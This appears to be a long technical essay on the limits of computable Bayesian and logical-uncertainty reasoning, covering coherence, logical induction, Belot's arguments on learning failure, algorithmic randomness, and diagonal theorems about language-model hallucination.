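No coherent probabilities are computable, because if they were, we could extract a computable complete extension of PA from them, and none exists. A diagonal argument gives the same result more directly. Suppose a program computes coherent probabilities P. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that estimates the probability of the sentence "program e outputs 0" to within 1/4, then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If e outputs 1, PA refutes the sentence, so its probability is 0 and the estimate was at most 1/4, but e outputs 1 only if the estimate is above 1/2. If e outputs 0, PA proves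 the sentence, so its probability is 1 and the estimate was at least 3/4, but e outputs 0 only if the estimate is at most 1/2. Both cases are impossible, so P is not computable.

Semicomputable probabilities do no better than computable ones. If the estimates for A and for "not A" both rise towards their limits, and the limits add up to 1, a program can wait until the two estimates add up to nearly 1. Each estimate is then close to its limit, so the probabilities are computable.

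### Logical omniscience

The sentence that a computable reasoner fails on in this argument gives the output of a program that finishes, so anyone could check it by running the program. A coherent reasoner must already know the result of every such computation, and more generally everything that follows from its axioms. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, PA proves it, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

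Some of these computations are far too long for anyone to carry out. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a tower of powers, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Nobody is likely to ever learn its first digit. About 30.1% of powers of three begin with a 1, so 30.1% seems the right probability that this one does, but coherence allows only 0 or 1.

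Many researchers have therefore studied programs whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that convergence alone guarantees little about the probabilities at any finite stage. The limiting probabilities cannot satisfy the full Gaifman condition, but perhaps they could satisfy the part that concerns Π1 sentences.

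### Sawin and Demski's theorem

That part requires the probability of every true Π1 sentence to tend to 1. This seems modest, since a reasoner that checks more and more cases without finding a counterexample should become confident.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that this confidence leads to what MIRI's *New report* calls "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short, true Π2 sentences. The proof uses two consequences of coherence: a "there is" sentence is at least as probable as each of its instances, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

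Let P be the limit of a program's estimates, and suppose P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. If a Σ2 sentence "there is an m such that for all n, F(m, n)" is true, then for some particular m, the Π1 sentence "for all n, F(m, n)" is true and has probability 1. The Σ2 sentence is at least as probable, so it also has probability 1. A false Π2 sentence is the negation of a true Σ2 sentence, so it has probability 0.

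Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01. A program could guess "true" whenever its current estimate was above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. For a true Π2 sentence the estimates would eventually stay above 0.005, and for a false one they would eventually stay below it. The guesses would therefore settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence, including those of the form "program p stops on every input", which no program can do. The same argument works for any level above 0, so some true Π2 sentences have probabilities as close to 0 as we like.

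We can even construct a true sentence whose probability is exactly 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that, on each input k = 1, 2, 3, ..., looks through the estimates for the sentence "program e stops on every input", starting from the kth, and stops when it finds one below 1/k. If the sentence were false, its probability would be 0. The estimates would then fall below 1/k for every k, so e would stop on every input, which would make the sentence true. So the sentence is true. This means that for every k, some estimate from the kth onwards is below 1/k, so the estimates tend to 0. Program e is the reasoner's program plus a few lines, so the sentence need not be much longer than a description of the reasoner.

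Some reasoners satisfy the theorem's assumptions, though not in an attractive way. One of them finds the truth in the limit about Σ1 and Π1 sentences. Among sentences with more alternations of quantifiers, it gives probability 1 to those that begin with "there is" and probability 0 to those that begin with "for all". It therefore disbelieves every Π2 sentence, including the twin prime conjecture.

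Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as a conflict with non-dogmatism, the requirement that a reasoner give probability 0 only to sentences it can refute. The result also shows that no program can approximate the prior that Hutter and colleagues constructed.

### Full coherence makes matters worse

The reasoner that judges sentences by their first quantifier is not coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues state that a fully coherent reasoner with computable approximations cannot give every true Π1 sentence a limiting probability of 1. So for fully coherent reasoners, the difficulty that Sawin and Demski found among Π2 sentences already arises among Π1 sentences.

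To see why, suppose a coherent, limit-computable P gives every true Π1 sentence a probability above 3/4. We construct a program e that makes an endless series of guesses, each 0 or 1. Let Z be the sentence "from some point on, all of e's guesses are 0", and let U be the same sentence with 1 in place of 0. Program e starts by guessing 0 and computes successive estimates of P(Z). It changes its guess to 1 when an estimate rises above 2/3, and back to 0 when one falls below 1/3. The estimates converge, so the guess changes only finitely often.

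Suppose the guess settles on 0. Then Z is true and follows from a true Π1 sentence, such as "all the guesses after the tenth are 0". So P(Z) is above 3/4, and the estimates eventually rise above 2/3 and change the guess to 1. Suppose instead the guess settles on 1. Then U is true and P(U) is above 3/4. Since Z and U exclude each other, P(Z) is below 1/4, and the estimates eventually change the guess back to 0. Both cases are impossible, so at least one true Π1 sentence A has a probability of 3/4 or less.

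If A has positive probability, we can condition P on A and get another coherent, limit-computable assignment. By the same argument, this new assignment gives some true Π1 sentence B a probability of at most 3/4, so P gives "A and B" a probability of at most 9/16. After 17 rounds, the combined sentence has a probability below 1% and is still equivalent to a single Π1 sentence. Every coherent reasoner that a program can approximate therefore gives some true Π1 sentences probabilities as close to 0 as we like.

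These are again results of the first kind, in which the missed truth depends on the reasoner. We can add any true sentence to PA as an axiom and build a limit-computable prior that is certain of it. So there is no single true sentence that every approximable reasoner misses, although there are streams that none of them predicts.

### What logical induction achieves

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a program that has reasonable beliefs long before the limit. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence A pays one dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for A on that day. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

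The other participants are traders, programs that each read the day's number and, in time polynomial in that number, produce a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if, judged by the truth values that the published theorems still allow, its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

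Suppose the deductive process has proved that a long-running program cannot output both 0 and 1, but shares in "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" sell for 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will have to pay out at most $1. If the mispricing continued, she could do this every day, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or less, even if the reasoner does not know which output is right.

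The traders' strategies must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false. A trader with a continuous strategy can't switch from buying to selling as the price rises without passing through a price at which it does neither. The algorithm combines the traders into a single supertrader, adding more each day, and sets prices at which this supertrader has almost nothing to gain.

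Many good properties follow from the absence of exploitation:

- For any sequence of theorems that a fast program can write down, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof appears much later.
- If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the probability that a late digit is a 7 tends to 10%.
- The price of each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent.
- In the limit, the probabilities dominate Solomonoff's universal prior.

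*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that the first property is easy to achieve alone, since a reasoner that believes everything has it. A reasoner can also easily believe exactly the theorems in the limit by waiting for their proofs. A logical inductor has to recognize patterns among the theorems before it finds their proofs, without believing the corresponding patterns of falsehoods.

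### What it believes about unprovable truths

A logical inductor is non-dogmatic, meaning that if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the inductor's probability for it in the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. So if a program never stops but PA cannot prove this, the inductor's probability that the program will stop does not tend to 0. But for any computable function f, its probability on day n that the program will stop within f(n) steps does tend to 0. Similarly, its probability on day n that PA proves a contradiction within f(n) symbols tends to 0, but its probability that PA is consistent stays below 1 in the limit.

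This fails the Gaifman condition, since every instance of the generalization has a limiting probability of 1 and the generalization itself does not. Garrabrant and colleagues give the condition up deliberately, because they require a computable procedure with coherent limits. Sawin and Demski's theorem therefore does not apply to their inductor, which does not give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. The argument about Π1 sentences does apply, because the inductor's limits are coherent and a program approximates them. So there are programs that never stop but whose limiting probability of never stopping is less than one in a million. The inductor gives a probability near 1 to the false claim that such a program stops, which goes beyond reasonable caution about an unproved generalization.

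If we added the consistency of PA to the axioms, the inductor's probability for that sentence would converge to 1. The stronger theory would still leave other truths unproved, including its own consistency.

The algorithm also has practical drawbacks. Since the limits are coherent, they are not computable, so no program can compute in general how many days the algorithm needs to come within a given distance of them. It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

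### A speaker who chooses what to reveal

The deductive process supplies theorems without regard to the reasoner, but a person presenting proofs might choose them to mislead. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that limits how far such proofs can shift the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner treats each revealed sentence as a random draw in which every undecided sentence has a fixed minimum chance of coming next. The probability of an undecided sentence therefore never falls below that minimum, whatever order the proofs come in, and the same holds for its negation.

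The usual Bayesian advice about selected evidence is similar. On hearing X from someone who chooses what to say, we should update on the fact that they said X, which requires a theory of how they choose. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that a listener who follows this advice cannot have all four of these properties:

1. The listener gives some probability to the speaker's listing any set of sentences that a program can list.
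2. The listener considers the speaker honest, so that the probability of X, given that the speaker claims X, is 1.
3. The probabilities of X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
4. The listener's probabilities are computable.

The third property is much weaker than coherence. The first does not conflict with Putnam's theorem. A speaker can repeat "1 = 1" while working out the next statement, so the listener only needs to consider speakers who always answer quickly, and one program can list them all.

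To prove this, suppose the speaker begins to list the theorems of PA. The hypothesis that the speaker is following a particular program for listing them keeps its weight while rival hypotheses lose theirs, so its probability eventually exceeds 0.9. The listener then gives each theorem a probability above 0.9 of being claimed at some time, and therefore of being true, because the listener takes the speaker to be honest. If PA refutes X, then "not X" is a theorem, so X has a probability below 0.1. A program with access to these beliefs could distinguish theorems from refutable sentences. The earlier argument about "program e outputs 0" rules this out, since it assumes only that a program can make this distinction.

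Demski calls the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because the proof requires positive weight on one particular order of the theorems, while the first property concerns only the set of theorems. A commenter suggested that this gap closes if the listener's hypotheses are programs. There are only countably many programs, so if together they have positive weight, at least one of them does.

Another commenter traced the difficulty to the assumption that the speaker is honest in everything they will ever say. Suppose Carol tells Alice the answers to questions, and Bob then tests Alice on them. Alice could learn the weaker rule that Carol is right about everything she says within the next 1,000 steps, and act on it without trouble. Demski accepted that this is tractable but found it unsatisfying, because Alice could not even suspect that Carol is perfectly honest. Doubting the speaker a little does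 not help, because if the listener gives perfect honesty any positive probability, her beliefs conditional on honesty are uncomputable.

A third objection was that the problem has little to do with selected evidence, because it arises whenever the listener is expected to know now everything a process will eventually list. Demski largely agreed that, as research, the argument is better seen as a limit on how much an untrollable prior can learn, and this seems the best reading. Although it is easy to predict the speaker's next statement, it is hard to know all the statements the speaker will eventually make, and a Bayesian who believes the next one must already have probabilities for them all.

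### Weaker kinds of coherence

Several proposals relax coherence. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) allows logically equivalent sentences to have different probabilities, though it still puts some constraints on related sentences. Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner should have to respect an implication only after proving it. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this does not tell the reasoner what to believe before the proof, which is when it most needs probabilities.

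Mercier and colleagues suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another. The reasoner would not have to know every theorem, only to draw single inferences, so that the probability of B, given A and "A implies B", is 1. The proposal leaves the details to future work. But this rule still makes a reasoner certain of every theorem if it is certain of the axioms of PA and of logic. Every theorem has a proof that uses only steps of this form, and the rule gives probability 1 to the result of each step in turn. If the reasoner also never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1, its beliefs separate theorems from refutable sentences and are again uncomputable. To remain computable, it would have to doubt some of the axioms or apply the rule only to inferences it has made.

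## How many truths a learner misses and whether it can know

Putnam's argument produces one stream that a given predictor misses. A predictor that failed only on that contrived stream would still be excellent, so we also need to know how common missed streams are. Belot argues that for every kind of learner he studied, failure is far more common than success, and that Bayesian reasoners must nevertheless be certain they will succeed.

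### Three ways to compare infinite sets

A total predictor learns only the countably many streams that it can generate from finite strings, so in terms of cardinality it misses nearly all streams.

We can also compare sets by probability and ignore any set of streams that has probability 0. The result then depends on whose probabilities we use.

Topology, the mathematics of closeness, provides a way to compare the sizes of sets of streams without probabilities. Two streams are close if they agree on a long opening string. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite string has an extension that no stream in the set begins with. For example, the set of streams that never contain two ones in a row is nowhere dense, because adding 11 to any string rules them all out. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a strategy for avoiding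 it, computable or not, and effectively meagre exactly when she can avoid it by following a program. Mathematicians treat meagre sets as negligible and call a property typical if only a meagre set of streams lacks it.

A set of streams can be meagre and still have probability 1. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability* (2024), gives a standard example, the set of streams in which the share of ones tends to 1/2. A fair coin produces such a stream with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. Yet the set is meagre, because on each turn Player 2 can add ones until they make up at least 90% of all the bits so far. After 1,000 bits, 9,000 ones are always enough. The share of ones then reaches 90% infinitely often, so it cannot tend to 1/2. If she also adds zeros on each turn until the share falls below 10%, it swings between these levels forever. Topologically typical streams behave this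 way, although a fair coin produces such a stream with probability 0.

Neither meagreness nor zero length is the more basic notion. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) cites a theorem that assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. The theorem says that we can pair off the real numbers so that swapping each number with its partner turns every meagre set into a set of total length zero, and vice versa.

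### Failure is the common case

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot compares the successes of several kinds of learner with their failures. Some learners predict bits, while others, called forecasters, receive data from a random source and try to match its probabilities for the next bit.

| Learner | Data | Standard of success | Where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any total predictor | Any stream | Errors stop | A countable set |
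| Any total predictor | Any stream | Error rate tends to 0 | An uncountable but meagre set |
| Computable total predictor | Computable streams | Either of the above | An effectively meagre set |
| Any forecaster | Any source | Forecasts approach the true chances, perhaps with rare lapses | An uncountable but meagre set |
| Computable forecaster | Computable sources | The same | An effectively meagre set |

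The counting argument fails once rare errors are allowed, because a predictor can then succeed on uncountably many streams. For example, a predictor that always answers 1 has an error rate that tends to 0 on every stream with ones everywhere except at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the bits can be anything. The set of streams on which a predictor succeeds is still meagre, because Player 2's earlier strategy against computable total predictors also works against uncomputable ones.

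Ordinary topology does not help with computable streams either. There are countably many, and every finite string can be extended to one that the predictor learns and to another that it misses. By a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński, any two countable sets of streams that contain extensions of every finite string have the same topological structure. Belot therefore uses the effective version of the game instead.

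If the data can be any stream, a predictor that is allowed rare errors can succeed on uncountably many streams instead of only countably many, but allowing it to hang does not have this effect. If the predictor and the data must both be computable, allowing the predictor to hang lets it succeed on classes that are not effectively meagre, but allowing rare errors does not.

No method is best, because every predictor has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite bit and learns none of the streams that the predictor learns. A forecaster's twin gives probability 0.9 to whichever bit the forecaster considers less likely. Their forecasts always differ by at least 0.4, so at every step one of them is at least 0.2 away from the true chance, and they cannot both learn the same source.

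We can still improve any total predictor by combining it with one that learns other streams. For a Bayesian forecaster, the obvious way is to mix its prior with another. Mixing works under a strict standard, which requires the forecaster's probabilities for every event, including events in the infinite future, to approach the true ones. If only the next bit matters, the broader prior can predict worse. Belot cites an example by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter in which a forecaster's next-bit probabilities converge to the true chances, but mixing in any amount of a certain other prior causes lapses that never stop, though they become rare.

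Belot concludes that to adopt a method of learning is to "make a bet about what the world is like". He also argues that comparing sizes cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past, since a predictor that expects this and its evil twin succeed on sets with the same structure. This is right if the data could be any stream. Someone who knows that the data come from repeated tosses of one coin has ruled out nearly all the streams that cause trouble, and can easily estimate the coin's bias. Belot also grants that his results about forecasters depend on a choice among several natural topologies for probability measures.

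### The argument for mandatory arrogance

*Bayesian Orgulity* concerns yes-or-no questions about the whole stream. For example, let R be the set of streams that eventually repeat some block of bits forever, as the binary digits of a fraction do. R is countable, and every finite string begins some streams in R and some outside it. A reasoner succeeds if its probability for R eventually stays at or above 1/2 when the stream is in R, and below 1/2 when it is not.

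A theorem that Paul Lévy proved in 1937 implies that every Bayesian assigns probability 1 to reaching the truth, even if it doesn't expect to predict well. For example, a reasoner with the fair-coin prior expects to guess half the bits wrong, but is certain it will reach the truth about R.

Belot calls a prior open-minded about R if, whatever the data so far, some further data would raise the probability of R to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. For example, a prior might put half its weight on a fair coin and divide the other half among the streams in R, with shares of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. Suppose the stream of all zeros has the 0.9 share. After ten zeros, the probability of R is about 99.9%. But each further bit that contradicts the remaining stream with the most weight cuts the weight of R at least tenfold, while it only halves the weight of the coin. Five such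 bits bring the probability of R below 1/2.

Player 2 can therefore defeat any open-minded reasoner. On each turn, she adds bits that raise the probability of R to at least 1/2, then bits that lower it below 1/2. On the finished stream, the reasoner never stops changing its mind about R, so it succeeds only on a meagre set of streams. Oddly, a closed-minded reasoner does better by this standard. The fair-coin prior gives R probability 0 whatever bits it sees, so it is wrong only about the countably many streams in R.

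Non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty, but Belot objects that only Bayesians must assign probability 0 to their own failure, which he says makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". Other Bayesians with typical priors would disagree with the open-minded reasoner, assigning probability 1 to its failure.

This confidence also doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. Any prior that gives some probability to every range of biases will converge to the true bias of a coin. But David Freedman proved in the 1960s that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the number of rainy days before the next dry one, typical priors converge to the truth only for a meagre set of hypotheses, and some lead the reasoner towards a particular false one. Better priors exist for this problem, but a Bayesian with a bad prior is just as confident of converging to the truth.

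Belot answers two defences a Bayesian might offer. The first is to dismiss the troublesome streams as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that all experience is a dream. But here the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about which stream is the true one, so these are not sceptical scenarios in the ordinary sense. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot replies with the example of Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion. Suppose each bit records which of two points on Hyperion's surface is nearer to Saturn. Someone who thinks the motion is probably chaotic, but possibly periodic in a complicated way, has no reason to let any finite record permanently settle which it is.

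### Does topology matter to a Bayesian?

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015, as quoted by Zaffora Blando, that topology deals with "closeness and limit point" while probability deals with rational degrees of belief, and that no general principle connects the two in the way Belot needs. The coin example supports him, because reasoners who had to take topologically typical streams seriously would have to doubt that the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin converges to one half.

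A weaker complaint that does not depend on topology still stands. A Bayesian can describe streams on which it would never reach the truth, but it must give probability zero to facing one of them. Brian Skyrms defended this requirement in 1984 by pointing out that the probabilities in the theorem are the reasoner's own degrees of belief, so it already believes that it is not facing such a stream. The required certainty is also less extreme than it sounds. It concerns only the infinite limit, so a Bayesian can think it very likely that it will still be wrong after a million observations.

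Others have proposed changing the theory. Huttegger suggested ignoring differences between events when only infinitely many observations could reveal them. Brian Weatherson recommended replacing a single prior with a set of priors. Adam Elga, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed giving up countable additivity, so that a reasoner can give its own failure a positive probability. The exact role of additivity is still under study. In 2021 Nielsen proposed conditions for a strong form of convergence, in which the probabilities approach the truth uniformly outside an event whose probability can be made as small as we like. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) disputes his proposal.

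Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks which questions cause the trouble. She considers priors that give every finite string a positive probability:

- If finitely many bits always settle a question, such as whether the first ten bits include a 1, the reasoner converges to the truth on every stream.
- If a finite number of bits can confirm the answer "yes", or can confirm "no", it converges on all but a meagre set. On the question whether a 1 ever appears, the fair-coin reasoner fails only on the stream of all zeros.
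- The same holds for questions that some method can decide in the limit, on every stream, after finitely many changes of mind.
- Above this level, which is where the question about R belongs, there are always questions on which the reasoner converges only on a meagre set.

Belot's argument therefore does not apply to many ordinary questions, but it applies at every higher level of complexity. Noise and computability impose further limits. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that there are properties of an unknown average that no computable method can test for, even if the only requirement is that the number of errors be finite with probability 1.

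### Success on random streams

Lévy's theorem gives success probability 1 without identifying the streams on which it occurs. For reasoners with computable priors, algorithmic randomness supplies a description. The idea is that a stream is random by a given prior if it has every property, of a certain computable kind, to which the prior gives probability 1. There are several versions:

- A Kurtz random stream has every probability-1 property that a program could eventually confirm from the data. For the fair-coin prior, containing a 1 is such a property.
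- A Martin-Löf random stream also passes stricter tests. Each test is a program that lists, for every n, strings with total probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a stream fails if it begins with a listed string for every n.
- A Schnorr random stream has to pass only those tests whose total probabilities a program can compute.

Zaffora Blando shows that on every Kurtz random stream, the reasoner converges to the truth about any quantity that a program can, with probability 1, compute from the data. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando match each of several classes of quantities with a kind of randomness. The reasoner converges to the truth about every quantity in a class on exactly the streams that are random in the matching sense. For example, the stream of all zeros is not random under the fair-coin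 prior, and a reasoner with that prior who observes it never stops expecting a 1 to appear.

In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger and colleagues use these results against sceptics about the convergence theorems. The results show that failure is not arbitrary, since a reasoner fails only on data that break some pattern it was certain of. But the patterns come from the prior, so the results give no assurance that real data will follow them.

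They also do not remove the conflict with topology. With a prior that gives every string a positive probability, the Kurtz random streams are typical in both senses. The Martin-Löf random streams have probability 1 but form a meagre set if the prior is also computable. For the fair coin, the earlier example shows that this set is meagre, because the share of ones in every Martin-Löf random stream tends to 1/2.

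Randomness also helps explain when reasoners come to agree. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* considers two reasoners with different computable priors. If every stream that is random by the first prior is also random by the second, then the first reasoner gives probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close. This holds for all the main kinds of randomness except Kurtz's. Reasoners who agree in this way can still share an error. Suppose one reasoner expects a fair coin throughout, and another expects the same except that the first toss is biased. They agree about which streams are random, and if the data are all zeros, both remain certain forever that a 1 will come.

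### The Bayes Blind Spot

Philosophers use the term "Bayes Blind Spot" for a different kind of limit, the set of probability assignments that a reasoner cannot reach from its prior in a single update. Suppose a ball is red, green or blue, each with probability 1/3. Conditionalization rules out colours and keeps the ratios among the rest, so it cannot produce the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule lets evidence change the probabilities of groups of colours without making any group certain, but it keeps the ratios within each group. If two colours share a group, they remain equally probable, so this rule cannot produce those probabilities either.

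If we draw all possible assignments as points in a triangle, the reachable ones form three lines. The blind spot is the rest of the triangle, which is nearly all of it by area and by topology. Computability plays no part in this, because a program can do all the arithmetic. Two updates can also reach an assignment that one cannot. For example, to reach 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first update can change the probabilities to 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, and the second can raise red and green together to 5/6. By contrast, when a learner misses a stream, more data from that stream do not help.

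### What a reasoner can find out about itself

A computable predictor can identify a stream that it misses. The recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own code and then carry out the diagonal construction against itself. But the predictor cannot learn from finite data whether it is facing a stream that it misses. Every finite string begins some streams that it misses and some that it does not, so a long run of errors or successes does not show whether it will keep making errors.

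Even with endless data, no method can reliably judge whether a total predictor's mistakes have ended. The streams that the predictor learns form a countable set that is dense, like R, and Belot's argument covers all such sets. An adversary can therefore defeat any such method, just as she can defeat any method of judging whether a stream is computable.

Half of the task is possible. A method can answer "yes, the mistakes will end" at every step except just after a mistake. If the mistakes do end, it settles on that answer, though nothing indicates that it has settled. If they continue, it keeps withdrawing the answer. A reasoner that knew how fast its estimates converge would know when to trust them, and Huttegger and colleagues also identify cases in which a program can compute such a rate.

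A Bayesian reasoner with a computable prior is also certain, whatever it has seen, that its data are Martin-Löf random by that prior. Zaffora Blando uses this example to show how success can be confined to a meagre set, since the reasoner is right only on the random streams. After a million zeros, a reasoner with the fair-coin prior is still certain that its data are random. A million zeros were extremely improbable by that prior, but every other string of that length was equally improbable.

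A reasoner can learn more by comparing its performance with another method's. A predictor that gives each zero a probability of 0.99 would have lost about 14,500 bits on the same data, while the fair-coin reasoner has lost a million. A reasoner that keeps such scores can discover that another method has done better so far, provided it has thought of that method, but it cannot tell whether the advantage will last.

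## Impossibility arguments applied to trained models

After training, a language model's weights are fixed. The model then takes any text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a short piece of text) by a fixed series of arithmetic steps. This computation always finishes, so if we restrict the tokens to 0 and 1, the model is a total computable predictor of the kind that Putnam's argument covers. There is therefore a computable stream of bits for which the model gives each bit, based on the bits before it, a probability of at most 1/2.

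### What the diagonal stream costs

Putnam's construction needs only about one run of the model per bit, so producing a million bits of the stream takes roughly as much compute as having the model write a million tokens.

The model's diagonal stream may also be simple. If the model reads only the latest k bits, each bit of the stream depends only on the k bits before it. There are 2ᵏ possible blocks of k bits, so some block eventually recurs, and the stream repeats from then on. It follows a law of finite span, like the streams that defeat Laplace's rule and its improved versions.

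The program for this stream consists of the first model's weights and a few extra lines, so a larger model could learn the stream by reproducing the first model's arithmetic and favouring the opposite bit. Training might not find weights that do this, but a programmer could write such a predictor directly, and it would need only slightly more computation per bit. The larger model has its own diagonal stream, which a still larger one could learn, so for each of these streams there is a model that could learn it.

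Further training does not exempt a model from the impossibility argument. If developers keep training it on the stream as the bits arrive, its weights change, but the training procedure is also a program, so the builder of the stream can run a copy of it. This requires one training update and one run of the model per bit.

### A theorem about hallucination

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument to claim that no training method can eliminate hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements by language models. They define a model as a computable function that returns a string for every string. The truth is another computable function, f, and f(s) is the only correct answer to question s. Training supplies correct question-and-answer pairs one at a time, and the model has a new state after each. The model hallucinates with respect to f if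 every state gives a wrong answer to at least one question. To avoid hallucinating, it must reach a state, after finitely many examples, in which it answers every question correctly.

The proof starts with any set of models that a program can list, such as all polynomial-time models. The program can also list all their states, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, and all questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let f(sᵢ) be a string that differs from the answers of g₀, g₁, ..., gᵢ to sᵢ. Then state gₖ is wrong about sₖ and every later question. We can compute each value of f with finitely many runs, so f is computable. A list of one model gives the theorem for any computable model.

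Xu and colleagues regard all existing language models as polynomial-time programs, so they all fail on a single f. But f is itself a model by their definition, though not one on the list, and it answers all these questions correctly. Their account of what a model can learn without hallucinating is essentially Bārzdiņš's theorem about total predictors and effectively countable classes.

The proof does not depend on what the questions mean. If sᵢ is "What is the capital of France?" and the listed models answer "Paris", then f makes some other string the correct answer. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate because the formal world of the proof is part of the real one. This does not follow, because the proof defines the truth function to contradict the models' answers, while the capital of France does not depend on them. The theorem also does not apply if questions have a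 maximum length, because there are then finitely many questions, and a large enough table could hold all the correct answers.

We can construct a version about real facts. Let p be a program that runs the model on the question "Does program p output yes?" and outputs the opposite answer. The recursion theorem lets p refer to itself. Anyone can find the right answer by running p, but a model that must answer yes or no will get it wrong. Every computable model forced to answer therefore gets some simple facts wrong, though these are facts about its own behaviour.

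*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and draws the broader conclusion that any enumerable collection of models must hallucinate on some inputs.

Xu and colleagues also tested models from 2023 and 2024. One task was to list every string of n letters made from a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so a polynomial-time model must fail for large enough n. All five models failed at n = 7, where the answer has only 128 strings and 896 letters, far too few for the time limit to matter. In another test, no model reliably returned the fifth character of 256-character strings. The theory allows a model to learn this task perfectly, so these errors, like those at n = 7, must have had causes other than the theoretical limits.

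### Rare errors and abstention

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. If question number i comes up with probability 2⁻ⁱ, the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) based their reply on this fact in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

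They first strengthened the negative theorem by constructing a single truth function on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. This is a result of the second kind, so the function has to be uncomputable. They then proved that a single learner succeeds, in a different sense, for every truth function and every probability distribution over questions. Given enough correct answers to questions drawn at random from the distribution, the learner will very probably have an error rate as low as we like on new questions from the same distribution.

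Their learner memorizes each question with its answer and returns a blank for any question it has not seen. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, for example, there are more than 10²⁸ possible questions of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case unless it assumes something about the truth function. They use memorization only to show that the diagonal theorem cannot explain a high error rate, which must come from the data or the algorithm.

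This is convincing when the questions come from the same source as the training data. It is less convincing if someone with access to the model chooses the questions, because they can search for the rare failures.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of common errors in base models, which are trained only to match the distribution of their training text. We can turn such a model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that if the model is calibrated in a weak sense, its error rate is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, no classifier can do better than chance, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2 and the model's is close to 1.

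They estimate how often this happens with a method of Turing's, which uses the share of examples that appear exactly once to estimate the probability of meeting something new. Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them state a birthday that appears only once. Their theorem implies, with 99% probability, that a calibrated base model is wrong at least 18% of the time. This result doesn't depend on computability, because the missing birthdays are not in the data.

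Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They say models keep guessing partly because of tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% confident. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this work, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

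Xu and colleagues had considered abstention and argued that the diagonal argument applies as soon as a model answers any question outside its training data. This is correct by their definition, because we can choose an f whose value on that question differs from the model's answer. But choosing such an f does not make the database system wrong about any real fact.

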